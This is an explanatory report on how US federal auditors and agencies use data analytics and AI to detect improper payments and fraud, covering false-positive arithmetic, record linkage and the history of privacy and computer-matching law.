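# AI and data analytics in US federal audits: fraud detection, merged databases and accountability

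## What a federal audit looks for and how software helps

A federal audit is an independent examination of how a United States government agency spends money, keeps its accounts or runs a program. Auditors look for payments that broke the rules, weak controls that let such payments through, and unsupported claims by managers. Agencies make far more payments than people can review, so auditors and agency staff have long used software to choose which ones to examine more closely. The software ranges from a single written rule to machine-learning models and, more recently, language models that analyze contracts and claims. Much of it works better with more records about more people, and some works only when one agency can see another's records, so privacy law often restricts the search for fraud.

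### Who examines federal spending

Responsibility for preventing improper payments starts with the agency that pays. An improper payment is one that the agency should not have made, made in the wrong amount or cannot document. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires agencies to identify the programs most prone to improper payments, publish estimates of those payments and plan corrections. Agencies follow guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service issues most federal payments for agencies and runs Do Not Pay, a service that lets them check a payee against death records and other lists before paying.

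Inspectors general work inside federal agencies but audit and investigate them independently, and they report to both Congress and the agency's head. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a legislative-branch agency that audits for Congress, describes them as the front line for investigating fraud. Each year, they also assess whether their agencies meet payment-integrity requirements. For fiscal 2024, they found that 12 of 24 major agencies fully did, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*, published in April 2026. GAO audits the government's consolidated financial statements, examines programs and recommends changes, but it does not prosecute.

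### Audits and management reviews

Auditors of government programs follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. They must plan their work to gather enough suitable evidence for each finding. GAO also shows the audited agency a draft before publishing and prints the agency's written objections.

*Independence*, a chapter of GAO's Yellow Book, requires auditors to be independent of the body they audit, both in their own minds and in the eyes of a reasonable, informed outsider. It lists the usual threats: an auditor may have made management decisions for the agency, may hold political convictions strong enough to bias the findings, or may answer to the officials under audit.

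GAO is protected against that last threat because it sits in another branch of government. In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House service with teams in the agencies, by executive order. MPR News' *DOGE tried assigning a team to the Government Accountability Office. It refused* (2025) reports that GAO turned the team away that May because executive orders do not bind it. Inspectors general have less protection, because the president can remove most of those at the large agencies. CBPP's *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, from a policy think tank critical of the removals, describes a mass firing at the start of 2025. Two weeks later the inspector general of the foreign-aid agency USAID lost his job too, after his office had warned that oversight of humanitarian aid was "largely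 non-operational".

A management review has none of these requirements. Officials, or people working for them, look through the agency's records and report what they find. Such a review can be accurate and useful, and the law obliges managers to check their own payments. But a reader has only the reviewers' word that they looked for evidence against their own conclusions. Two federal auditors who spoke anonymously in WIRED's *‘It’s a Heist’* said DOGE's reviews were not comparable to a Yellow Book audit. Two anonymous critics are weak evidence, but GAO's later check of DOGE's published savings is stronger. AP's *DOGE overstated savings on federal receipts website, auditors find* (2026) reports that of the 264 leases DOGE listed for termination, 108 were already coming to an end when DOGE was created. DOGE had also claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Department contract that was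 never terminated.

### Improper payments and fraud

An agency official can decide that a payment was improper, but only a court or another adjudicator can decide that it was fraud, which means obtaining something of value by willful deception. According to GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud* (December 2023), all fraudulent payments are improper, but many improper payments involve no deceit. For example, a clerk may enter the wrong income, or an agency may pay a claimant less than the law provides.

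For fiscal 2025, 15 agencies estimated improper payments of about $186 billion across 64 programs. Overpayments made up $153 billion of that and underpayments $10 billion. Another $14 billion was "unknown", meaning that there was too little paperwork to tell whether the payments were proper, and $8 billion went to the right people in the right amount but through a process that broke a rule. The total rose by $24 billion from the year before, largely because several programs resumed reporting estimates after a year without them, so the rise is weak evidence that agencies became more careless. The total remains well below the fiscal 2021 peak of $281 billion.

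An agency estimates its improper payments by drawing a statistically valid sample of a program's payments, checking the documents behind each one and projecting the error rate onto everything the program spent. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (food stamps) had an error rate of 10.9 percent on roughly $94 billion in spending, which gives an estimate of $10.2 billion. Each estimate has a margin of error, and some programs produce no estimate. The total therefore leaves out Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash-aid program that spent about $16.5 billion in the year. The method is also poor at finding fraud. Reviewers count a payment as improper if a form is missing, even when the claimant is honest, but they seldom check whether a document is forged, so a good forgery may pass.

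The fraud figure comes instead from a simulation. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated the government's direct losses from fraud at between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, using data from fiscal 2018 to 2022. GAO collected investigation records from the inspectors general of 12 agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal obligations. It sorted the cases into fraud established by an adjudicator, detected potential fraud, and undetected potential fraud. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a plausible value for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of cases and the loss in each, adds up the losses, and repeats the process many times. The published range covers the middle 90 percent of the results.

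No data exist on undetected fraud, so GAO had to infer it from detected fraud, and it tried several models of how the two relate. OMB objected that the upper figure was implausible. It excluded spending it thought carried little risk, such as interest on the public debt, applied GAO's top percentage to the rest, and got what it considered an absurd loss rate for ordinary programs. GAO replied that nobody should apply a government-wide percentage to parts of the government, and that the model was based on real case data from the inspectors general. That reply addresses the complaint about missing data, but the estimate of undetected fraud still depends on assumptions, which is one reason the range is so wide. Agencies reported only $4.4 billion to $7.3 billion a year in confirmed fraud over the same period. That count is too low because it leaves out settlements, and because the Defense Department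 reported zero for fiscal 2021 although its own inspector general had counted at least $1.1 billion.

The $186 billion improper payment total and the fraud estimate cover different spending. The improper payment total covers 64 programs in one year and includes $21 billion for the Earned Income Tax Credit. The fraud estimate covers federal spending generally in earlier years, including pandemic spending, and excludes tax credits. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake because neither is part of the other. Adding $186 billion to either end of the fraud range would also be a mistake because fraudulent payments are improper payments, so the sum would count some money twice.

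### How the software works

The simplest tool is a fixed rule. A programmer writes a condition, such as "flag any loan to a business that opened after the cut-off date", and the software tests every record against it. This requires one file with accurate fields and a correct reading of the law. A flag shows that a recorded value met the condition, which may be enough to call the payment improper but does not show intent. Rules can find a great deal without AI. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by GAO's chief scientist to a House subcommittee, describes a check of the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent to businesses during the pandemic. The Small Business Administration applied rules to all loans made before September 2020 and identified $4.7 billion that went to ineligible borrowers or was spent on unauthorized things.

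Computer matching compares two files to find people or payments that appear in both, or that conflict. It needs a shared identifier, usually a Social Security number, and the legal right to combine the files. The practice has a history of linking errors and is subject to privacy statutes. GAO compared recipients of a health insurance tax credit with death records and found more than 58,000 matches, about 0.4 percent of recipients in plan year 2023. In about 7,000 cases the recorded death came before enrollment, which suggests a stolen identity or a bad record. Most of the others may have died during the year, with payments continuing until the insurer learned of the death. The match shows that two records conflict, but someone still has to find out which one is wrong and why.

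Agencies' own accounts of their errors suggest how much matching could prevent. For fiscal 2022, they attributed $145 billion of improper payments, 59 percent of the total, to a failure to use information the payer could already access. They attributed another $36 billion, or 14.5 percent, to information that existed but that the payer could not access, in some cases because a statute prevented it. The first amount is about four times the second, which suggests that lack of access is not the main problem. The categories are rough, though, and OMB tells agencies to treat them as a starting point for finding the true cause.

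Anomaly detection software calculates what is normal for a group of similar payees and flags values far outside that range, often by counting how many standard deviations separate them from the group's average. It doesn't need a list of past frauds, but it does need a sensible peer group and enough history. It would flag a Medicaid provider whose claims put the same patient in two distant towns on one afternoon, or a thousand benefit applications filed within a few minutes. A flag shows that something is unusual, but not necessarily fraudulent, since a clinic that treats the sickest patients in a state is also unusual. The software can also miss fraud when the charges look ordinary. According to media reports that GAO cites, an alleged ring billed Medicare more than $2 billion for medical equipment from 2022 onward by spreading small charges over many patients.

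In many programs, risk scores from supervised models now determine who gets checked first. Thomas (2025), in *Fraud and Improper Payments*, earlier testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, explains that these models are trained on past payments labeled, for example, as accurate, improper but not fraudulent, or fraudulent. The algorithm finds statistical relationships between the payments' features and their labels, then uses them to score new payments. A high score means that a payment resembles those that people labeled improper or fraudulent, but it does not establish that the new payment is either.

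The labels used to train fraud-detection models are their weak point, because adjudicated fraud is scarce and the cases that reach an adjudicator are not a representative sample. One inspector general's office told GAO that it generally opened certain contract fraud investigations only for contracts of at least $2 million with an estimated loss of at least $500,000, while for some kinds of direct assistance the threshold was $30,000. A model trained on such cases learns partly what fraud looks like and partly what investigators chose to pursue. If an agency labels every suspicious case as fraud to get more examples, it trains the model on unproven suspicions.

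Network analysis searches for links between records. The software treats people, firms, bank accounts and addresses as points, connects any two that share something, and looks for dense clusters. This can expose a fraud ring whose individual claims all look normal, like the small equipment charges. It also needs more personally identifiable information (data that can identify a person) than the other methods, because it can detect a shared bank account only if someone has combined the records that list it. A cluster shows only that records share a detail, which can happen without fraud when people use the same homeless shelter or tax preparer, or belong to a large family.

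Language models, the newest of the tools, can process text that the other methods cannot use directly, such as contracts, invoices and case notes. An analyst supplies the documents and a question, and the model returns a summary, a set of extracted fields or a judgment such as "this service duplicates another". A person can check an extracted date or amount against the page it came from. A judgment is harder to check because it depends on the question's wording and on facts that may not be in the file. Even if a model extracts the figures from a forged invoice correctly, the figures are still false, and generative AI also makes forgery easier, as GAO noted in its fraud estimate. Thomas reported that officials at five agencies told GAO that strict data security rules might keep them from generative AI research in some areas of their work.

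### What a flag is worth

Suppose a program makes 1,000,000 payments and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are fraudulent. A model catches 90 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990,000 legitimate payments. It therefore flags 9,000 fraudulent payments and produces 49,500 false positives. About 15 percent of the 58,500 flagged payments are fraudulent.

That result surprises people because "catches 90 percent" sounds like "is right 90 percent of the time". The two differ whenever fraud is rare. The share of correct flags is

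pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

where p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, c the share of fraud that the model catches and w the share of legitimate payments that it wrongly flags. With the same model and a fraud rate of 0.1 percent, fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be right. At a fraud rate of 10 percent, two in three would be.

An agency can also change the threshold, the score above which the software flags a payment. The 90 percent row below repeats the example above, and the other rows use invented but plausible rates for the same million payments.

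| Threshold | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments flagged | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 9,700 | 148,500 | 6% | 300 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 6,000 | 4,950 | 55% | 4,000 |
| Very high | 30% | 0.05% | 3,000 | 495 | 86% | 7,000 |

The best threshold in the table depends on what happens after a payment is flagged. If an auditor spends ten minutes on each flagged file, the medium threshold works well, because the 58,500 payments the model selects include 9,000 frauds, while a random selection of the same size would include about 585. If a flag stops the payment, the same threshold holds up more than five legitimate payments for every fraudulent one. Thomas warned about these delays, which hurt small businesses and people who live on Social Security. Agencies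 still have a reason to act early, because money is hard to recover once it has been paid out, a problem that auditors call "pay and chase".

Further checking makes a weak signal usable. If the 58,500 flagged payments went through a second test that was just as accurate and whose errors were unrelated to the model's, it would keep 8,100 of the frauds and only 2,475 of the legitimate payments. About 77 percent of what remained would be fraud. The independence of the errors matters a great deal, because a reviewer who sees only the score, or the faulty record behind it, adds almost nothing. A reviewer who telephones the payee or asks for the original document brings in evidence that the model never had. Even after an independent second test, nearly a quarter of the remaining cases would be legitimate, and neither test would have measured whether anyone meant to deceive.

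## Computer matching and the privacy laws it prompted, 1965 to 2016

Matching and network analysis both require combining records held by different offices. The American dispute over whether the government should combine them began with statistics rather than fraud detection. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) recounts how social scientists in the early 1960s wanted to use data that agencies had collected at public expense, but often could not even find out what existed. A committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles counted more than 600 major data sets at 20 agencies, stored on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. In April 1965 it proposed a National Data Center to preserve the files and make them available to researchers.

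Edgar Dunn, whom the Bureau of the Budget (now OMB) hired to review the plan, thought linking records was a bigger problem than storing them. Researchers needed to link records in different files, and the scattered system made that very hard. Another committee endorsed the center in October 1966, arguing that it would save money, reduce how many questions the government asked the public and enforce uniform confidentiality rules.

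Congress was hostile to the proposed statistical center. Software that links records for a statistician can also link them for an investigator, and at hearings in 1966 the center's supporters could not explain how it would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired a House subcommittee on privacy, accepted that they did not intend to compile dossiers, but he worried about what a statistical center "could turn into as the years roll by". In August 1968 the subcommittee recommended postponing the center until experts worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

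Stopping the center did not affect the records that agencies already held. A Senate survey in 1966 had found more than three billion records on individuals, including criminal histories, mental health records and financial details. The survey concluded that much of the information was irrelevant and that agencies did not always enforce their own confidentiality rules.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

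In its 1973 report, *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, a committee advising the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) proposed a code of fair information practice. The code would ban secret systems of personal records. People could find out what a record about them contained and how an organization used it, correct it, and stop the organization from using the information for a new purpose without their consent. Organizations would have to make sure their data were reliable enough for the intended use and guard against misuse. Computer matching conflicts with the rule about new purposes almost by definition, because it uses records collected for one purpose, such as running a payroll, for another, such as checking welfare claims.

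The Watergate scandal and revelations about FBI surveillance of political groups gave the code enough support to become law. According to *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, the bill was meant to prevent overbroad investigation and "record surveillance" of law-abiding citizens. President Gerald Ford signed it on December 31, 1974.

The act's central rule forbids an agency to disclose a record from a system of records, even to another agency, without the written consent of the person concerned. A system of records is a group of records from which staff retrieve information by name or another personal identifier. The rule therefore does not cover files that staff search in other ways, such as by date or region, even if the files contain names. It protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. It binds federal agencies but not the states, which run many of the benefit programs those agencies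 want to check.

The Privacy Act's ban on disclosing records without consent now has twelve exceptions. Under the need-to-know exception, an agency's own staff may see a record if they need it for their duties. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) points out that the act never defines "need". Judges have asked whether the official examined the record as part of assigned duties and had to do so to perform them properly. Courts found in the DOGE cases of 2025 and 2026 that this test is harder to apply to an analyst who wants a whole database than to a clerk who opens one file.

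The routine-use exception lets an agency send records elsewhere without consent if it has published the use and the use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses, and the act does not define "compatible". Clarke (1995), in *Computer Matching by Government Agencies*, argued that agencies came to treat the efficient running of the whole federal government as a routine use, which permitted almost any transfer. The history of Project Match gives this sweeping charge some support, though Clarke is a critic of data surveillance. Other exceptions allow disclosure under court orders, to law enforcement agencies that request records in writing, to Congress, and to GAO, which can obtain identifiable records for its audits without relying on a routine use.

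Public notices are the main check on routine uses. For each system of records, an agency must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, listing whose records it holds, what they contain and who may receive them. The agency must allow 30 days for comment on a new routine use, but can then proceed without outside approval. The original bill would have created a permanent privacy commission, but Clarke writes that Congress dropped it under threat of a veto and gave oversight to OMB, whose main concern is the budget.

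Several provisions concern data quality. An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose. If the information could cause someone to lose a benefit, the agency must collect it from that person as far as practicable. This qualification leaves room for matching, because people who hide income are unlikely to report it accurately. Records must be accurate, timely and complete enough for fair decisions, and people may inspect and correct their own. Agencies can exempt many law enforcement systems from these duties.

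The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to record the date, nature and purpose of each disclosure, along with the recipient's name and address, and to keep that record for at least five years. The requirement does not cover disclosures to the agency's own employees who need the information for their work, or releases under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency can therefore comply with this provision without tracking which employees opened a file.

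The security provision requires "appropriate" administrative, technical and physical safeguards against foreseeable harm. It does not specify which safeguards, so an agency with weak passwords and one with strong encryption could both claim to comply. Technical standards came from later laws.

### Suing under the Privacy Act

A person can sue to see or correct a record, and a court can order the agency to comply. The act also provides damages of at least $1,000 for a wrongful disclosure, but only if the disclosure had an adverse effect on the person and the agency acted intentionally or willfully. Two Supreme Court decisions have made these damages much harder to get.

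*Doe v. Chao* (2004) arose because the Labor Department had put the Social Security numbers of people claiming black lung benefits on hearing notices sent to other claimants, employers and lawyers. A claimant suing as Buck Doe described his distress but had little other evidence of harm. The Court held that only people who proved some actual damages could receive the $1,000 minimum.

*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) began with a computer match. Transportation Department investigators gave the Social Security Administration identifying details of about 45,000 pilots in northern California, and Social Security compared them with its records of benefit recipients. The match exposed Stanmore Cooper, a pilot who had hidden his HIV infection from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but reported it to claim disability benefits. Cooper pleaded guilty to a false-statement charge. He then sued over the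 exchange of his records, and a district judge found that the government had violated the Privacy Act. The Supreme Court held that "actual damages" under the Act meant proven financial loss, and Cooper had claimed only emotional distress. The majority reasoned that courts cannot award damages against the government unless Congress has clearly authorized them.

After *Cooper*, someone whose medical record an agency willfully and unlawfully discloses can recover nothing under the act if the disclosure caused them no financial loss. The act makes a willful disclosure by an official a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $5,000, but only prosecutors can bring that charge. Courts have also generally allowed injunctions under the act only to let people see or correct their records, so people who want to stop a transfer usually have to sue under the general law on agency action. Congress's Office of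 Technology Assessment (OTA) reported in 1986 that critics already questioned whether people could make real use of the act's remedies.

Together, these gaps could allow the kind of central file that Gallagher had opposed. Brookings describes how an agency could set up a new system of records for preventing fraud and publish the required notice, while other agencies published routine uses that let them supply it with data. A judge might find such a broad purpose incompatible with the agencies' reasons for collecting the data. But if the judge accepted it, the Privacy Act's procedures would not stop the database.

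### Project Match

In 1977 HEW itself ran the match that tested the routine-use exception. Its secretary, Joseph Califano, announced Project Match, a comparison of federal payrolls with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash welfare program. *Project Match* (Jacobson, 1977), a memorandum to personnel directors from the Civil Service Commission's executive director, explained that a name on both lists was only a reason to check, because a federal job did not by itself disqualify a family. The first run, in Washington, D.C., had produced more than 1,700 raw matches, and Jacobson expected many of these people to be entitled to their benefits. Nobody was to reveal a name or take action before a thorough review.

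Government lawyers disagreed about whether the project was legal. OTA records that the Commission's general counsel objected that the government had not collected employee data to detect welfare abuse, and that nothing at that stage indicated a probable violation by any particular employee. The Commission released its tapes anyway, reasoning that HEW could have obtained the information under the Freedom of Information Act. The Defense Department published a new routine use. The Justice Department opposed notifying employees because it regarded the project as law enforcement. Opponents thought this was hard to reconcile with calling the transfers routine. Officials eventually found a legal justification for every transfer. OMB conceded that compatibility of purpose was "ultimately largely a matter of judgment".

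Clarke gives the fullest account of what happened to the matches:

| Stage | Number | Share of raw matches |
|---|---|---|
| Raw matches | 33,000 | 100% |
| Left after filtering | 7,100 | 21.5% |
| Investigated internally | 638 | 1.9% |
| Prosecuted | 55 | 0.17% |
| Convicted | about 35 | 0.1% |

All the convictions were for minor offenses. No one went to prison, and the fines totaled less than $10,000. Time reported an early count of 26,334 matches from a list of 1.8 million civilian employees. Clarke's figure of about 3 million employees probably includes military payrolls, which would help explain the larger number of matches.

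Convictions are a poor measure of the project's value, though, because they leave out people who were overpaid without committing a provable crime. Time also reported on a pilot among HEW's own 6,000 Washington employees. It produced 216 raw matches, which included 77 people who were ineligible and 39 more who received too much, so 54 percent of the matches revealed an improper payment. A pilot at one employer may not represent the whole country, and the filtering of the national list suggests a lower rate nationally. HEW could have settled the question by checking all 7,100 remaining cases, but according to OTA the project generated more information than officials could follow up. The evidence that matching finds payment errors is much stronger than the evidence that it finds criminals.

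### When the identifier is wrong

Most early matches relied on Social Security numbers, but many numbers in the welfare files were missing or wrong. *Duplicate Welfare Payments in New York Jurisdictions* (Bernstein, 1978) described a GAO comparison of the AFDC rolls of New York City and three nearby counties. About 18 percent of the roughly 1.09 million recipients had no number on file. Among the others, GAO found about 4,000 matching numbers, including 848 across jurisdictions. Local officials who checked the cross-jurisdiction matches found only about ten cases to close, reduce or pursue. They attributed many of the other matches to wrong numbers, relatives using the same number or closed cases still on the rolls.

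Matching could pay for itself even when it found few cases. New York City separately matched its own roll and closed or reduced 171 cases as a result, with expected savings of about $438,000 a year. GAO had also planned to match on names, birth dates and addresses, but gave up because the jurisdictions stored them differently. New York City, for instance, recorded the month and year of birth but not the day.

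Massachusetts had worse results when it compared welfare recipients with bank records in 1982. According to OTA, the match identified about 600 people whose accounts seemed to exceed the program's limit, and about 160 of them received termination notices. More than 110 of those notices were based on bad information. Some involved a wrong Social Security number. In others the account was real, but the money was in trust for burial expenses, so matching names and numbers correctly would not have prevented the mistake.

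Recipients in the same state had already sued over an earlier match. In *15,844 Welfare Recipients v. King*, a federal judge temporarily restrained a fraud investigation that the state had based on a computer match in 1979. OTA found that such lawsuits were uncommon.

OTA's survey of federal agencies suggests that the quality of matches varied widely. Agencies knew the number of records matched, hits and verified hits for only 20 percent of the matches they reported. For those matches, the share of hits that proved accurate ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent. The Education Department said it had verified all 46,860 hits from a search for current and former federal employees behind on student loans. The Veterans Administration verified about 23 percent of its 5,166 hits, and the Commerce Department about 10 percent of its 98.

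The best evidence for matching came from the economists David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf, whose work OTA summarized. They found that wage matching at four welfare agencies returned between $1.19 and $2.67 for every dollar spent, without counting any deterrent effect. They had chosen agencies with good wage data and careful follow-up, and cautioned that matching might not pay for itself without them.

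### Linking records without a shared number

When a number is missing or unreliable, software has to use other details to decide whether two records belong to the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistical office, published the standard method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). It uses two probabilities for each field the files share. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors, moves and name changes keep it below 1. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, which is about one half for sex and tiny for a full date of birth.

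If the field agrees, the software adds a weight of log2(m/u) to the pair's score. If it disagrees, the software adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each additional point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. The software links pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one and sends those in between to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false links and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for the clerk.

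Suppose that a payroll and a welfare roll each list an Ana Castillo, female, born on May 14, 1951, but at different ZIP codes. With invented but plausible probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | Agrees | +9.89 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | Agrees | +6.49 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.00004 | Agrees | +14.57 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | Agrees | +0.99 |
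| ZIP code | 0.80 | 0.001 | Disagrees | −2.32 |
| Total | | | | +29.62 |

A score of 29.62 means that this pattern is about 820 million times as likely if the records belong to one person as if they belong to two. The chance that the pair is a true match also depends on how rare true matches are. Two files of a million people each make 10^12 possible pairs, and if 10,000 people are in both files, only one pair in 100 million is a true match. Multiplying those odds by 820 million gives odds of about 8 to 1 in favor of a true match, so roughly one in nine pairs with this score would join two different people. In these files, an upper threshold of 33 would correspond to about a 99 percent chance of a true match and a lower threshold of 20 to about 1 percent. The Castillo pair falls between the two thresholds, so it would go to a clerk.

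A more common surname would be weaker evidence. If one person in 100 had the name instead of one in 1,000, its weight would drop to 6.57, the total to 26.30 and the chance of a true match to about 45 percent. Software that uses one average u for every surname will therefore wrongly link people with common surnames more often than others. Adding the weights is also valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of each other, which they don't for twins, or for a father and son who share a name and an address.

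Even a tiny error rate matters when software compares a trillion pairs of records. If one pair in a billion becomes a false link, there will be about 1,000 false links. If the software also finds 9,500 of the 10,000 true matches, nearly one link in ten is false. If only 1,000 people are in both files and the software finds 950 of them, more than half of the links are false. Doubling the size of both files quadruples the number of pairs and false links, but only about doubles the number of true matches.

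Programmers reduce the problem by comparing only pairs of records that share a detail, such as the year of birth. This removes most of the pairs and many of the false links, but it also misses every true match in which one file has the wrong year.

### The matching act of 1988

After Project Match, agencies matched more and more records with little supervision. The HEW Office of Inspector General's *Annual Report* (1979) asked Congress to endorse regular matching of state welfare rolls against payrolls, death records and other benefit files. OTA estimated that the number of federal matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. OMB's first guidelines, from 1979, allowed a match only if its financial benefit clearly outweighed its cost and the potential harm to individuals. But agencies made quick estimates to satisfy the rule, the public hardly ever commented, and OMB never disapproved a match.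 OMB dropped the cost-benefit requirement in 1982.

Congress both promoted and restricted computer matching. The Deficit Reduction Act of 1984 required states to check the income of people in several benefit programs against other records. It also barred agencies from cutting a benefit based on such a check until they had independently verified the information. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act to extend that protection and add others.

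The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* explains that the 1988 act covers computerized comparisons for administering federal benefit programs or using federal personnel and payroll records. The comparisons may involve two federal agencies, or a federal agency and a state or local one. The act does not cover matches for other purposes, such as finding people for immigration enforcement. It also excludes matches that use only an agency's own systems of records, unless the purpose is to take adverse action against federal personnel. The act therefore gives federal employees more protection than benefit recipients when an agency compares two of its own files.

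Before running a match that the act covers, agencies must sign a matching agreement. It sets out the purpose and legal authority, the expected results and savings, the records involved, and the rules for security, further disclosure and destruction of the data. It lasts up to 18 months, and the agencies can extend it for another year. The agreement must include any assessments of the records' accuracy, but the act does not set a maximum error rate or require agencies to measure how often their software links the wrong people.

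A data integrity board at each participating agency must approve the agreement. The board is made up of the agency's senior officials, including its inspector general, who may not chair it. It normally needs a cost-benefit analysis before it can approve a match. This arrangement is weak because the officials who judge the match work for the agency that wants it. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that the review process had not led the new boards to refuse or cancel any match, and found no evidence that they used privacy requirements to decide whether to approve one. GAO also found that the boards were not fully reviewing proposals, which makes it less likely that they refused none simply because agencies had learned to propose only good matches. A later GAO report, summarized by The IT Law Wiki, still called for proper cost-benefit procedures and annual reviews.

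The act's protections for individuals are more concrete. Agencies must tell applicants that their information may be checked by matching. Before an agency cuts, suspends or denies a benefit because of a match, it must independently verify the amount of income or assets, whether the person actually had the use of them, and when. Checking for actual use would have caught the Massachusetts burial accounts. The agency must then notify the person and allow time to contest the finding, usually 30 days unless the program's own rules set another period.

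Amendments in 1990 weakened the verification rule. A board can waive it when the data only identify a person and state the benefits that another agency paid, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. But linkage can attach an accurate record to the wrong person. The notice period gives that person a chance to object if the letter arrives and they understand it in time.

### Tax records, impact assessments and security

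Congress gave tax records stronger protection than other files. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, as amended in 1976, makes returns and return information confidential unless the code itself authorizes disclosure. An agency cannot create a new exception by publishing a routine use. Willful unauthorized disclosure is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. A taxpayer can collect $1,000 for each unauthorized disclosure without proving a loss, which the Privacy Act does not allow.

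The secrecy of tax data soon hindered the search for fraud. HEW's inspector general wanted interest and dividend data to find unreported assets, and estimated that access would save $45 million a year in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled. In *Tierney v. Schweiker* (1983), a federal appeals court considered the Social Security Administration's attempt to get such data. Judge Abner Mikva wrote that Congress had ordered the agency to verify incomes but had made tax data secret, and that none of the existing exceptions applied. Congress added an exception the next year in the Deficit Reduction Act.

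Congress can loosen Section 6103 and has added many exceptions for benefit programs, debt collection and criminal investigations. The section protects information that the tax agency receives or produces, but not the same facts in someone else's files. For example, federal tax secrecy does not cover wage reports that a state collects directly from employers for its unemployment program.

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to assess the privacy impact of technology that handles identifiable information about the public before developing or buying it. The agency must explain what it will collect and why, who will receive the information, what choices people have and how it will secure the data. It must publish the assessment if practicable. The law does not require an agency to abandon a project that the assessment shows to be intrusive. The section exempts national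 security systems and gives the people whose data are involved no right to sue.

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which Congress updated in 2014 as the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (both known as FISMA), adds technical detail that the Privacy Act lacks. Agencies rate each system by how much damage a breach would do, then choose controls from standards issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These controls include least privilege (giving each user only the access the task requires) and access logs. Inspectors general or outside auditors evaluate each agency's program every year. FISMA protects data only against unauthorized use. If a senior official authorizes someone to copy an entire database, security staff can object to the risk, but the Privacy Act governs whether that person has a lawful need for the records.

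### The inspector general exemption

Under the matching act, an inspector general who wanted to compare one agency's payments with another agency's records needed an agreement and the approval of data integrity boards, including one at the agency under audit. Inspectors general complained that this process delayed their work and compromised their independence. In 2010 Congress exempted fraud matches by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 extended the exemption to every federal inspector general, so comparisons they conduct for an audit, investigation or other authorized review no longer count as matching programs.

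The exemption resolves the independence objection, but it also covers a comparison by an agency "in coordination with" its inspector general, and the act does not specify how much coordination is enough. An agency could therefore run a match without the agreement it would otherwise need if its inspector general took part.

The 2016 act leaves the Privacy Act's ban on disclosure in place, so an agency still needs an exception, such as a routine use, before it can share records with another. But the matching act's duties to verify a match independently and give notice before cutting a benefit apply only to matching programs, not to an inspector general's comparison. When such a comparison flags a benefit recipient, protection against a false match depends on the benefit program's rules and the constitutional right to due process.

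## Fraud analytics in federal programmes, 2009 to 2024

The 2009 stimulus law created the Recovery Board, a group of inspectors general, to oversee a program that grew, by the board's count, to $840 billion. In October 2009, seven years before Congress exempted all inspectors general from the matching rules, the board opened a shared data center, the Recovery Operations Center, to look for fraud among recipients. Over the next few years, Medicare, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and Treasury built much larger systems to screen claims, tax refunds and payments. All of these systems produced useful leads, but their savings are harder to establish because agencies often counted the money their software had flagged rather than the money they recovered or never paid.

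### The Recovery Operations Center

The center's analysts combined federal records with commercial data and public information such as news articles. GAO's *Federal Spending Accountability* (2015) describes their two main methods. Link analysis is network analysis that also includes awards and past misconduct. Text mining searches thousands of documents for words that suggest risk. The inspector general of the Appalachian Regional Commission, a small development agency, used text mining on past audit reports to decide which grantees to examine first.

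In one case, a federal agency asked about a company that was behind on a federal debt. The analysts found that the company had won a $6.4 million stimulus award, although it was not in the government's register of contractors and had never received a federal award before. A news article described it as a joint venture between a second company and an individual. Prosecutors had indicted four of the second company's employees for fraud in 2006, and the government had barred three of them from federal contracts. The individual was the registered agent of 42 companies with vague names. Fifteen used his Florida home as their address. The other 27 shared an address in Gary, Indiana, with the company that owed the debt, and a map showed that the address was a vacant lot. None of this proves fraud, since registered agents often represent many companies, but it gave investigators specific things to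 check, and most of it was not in the award file.

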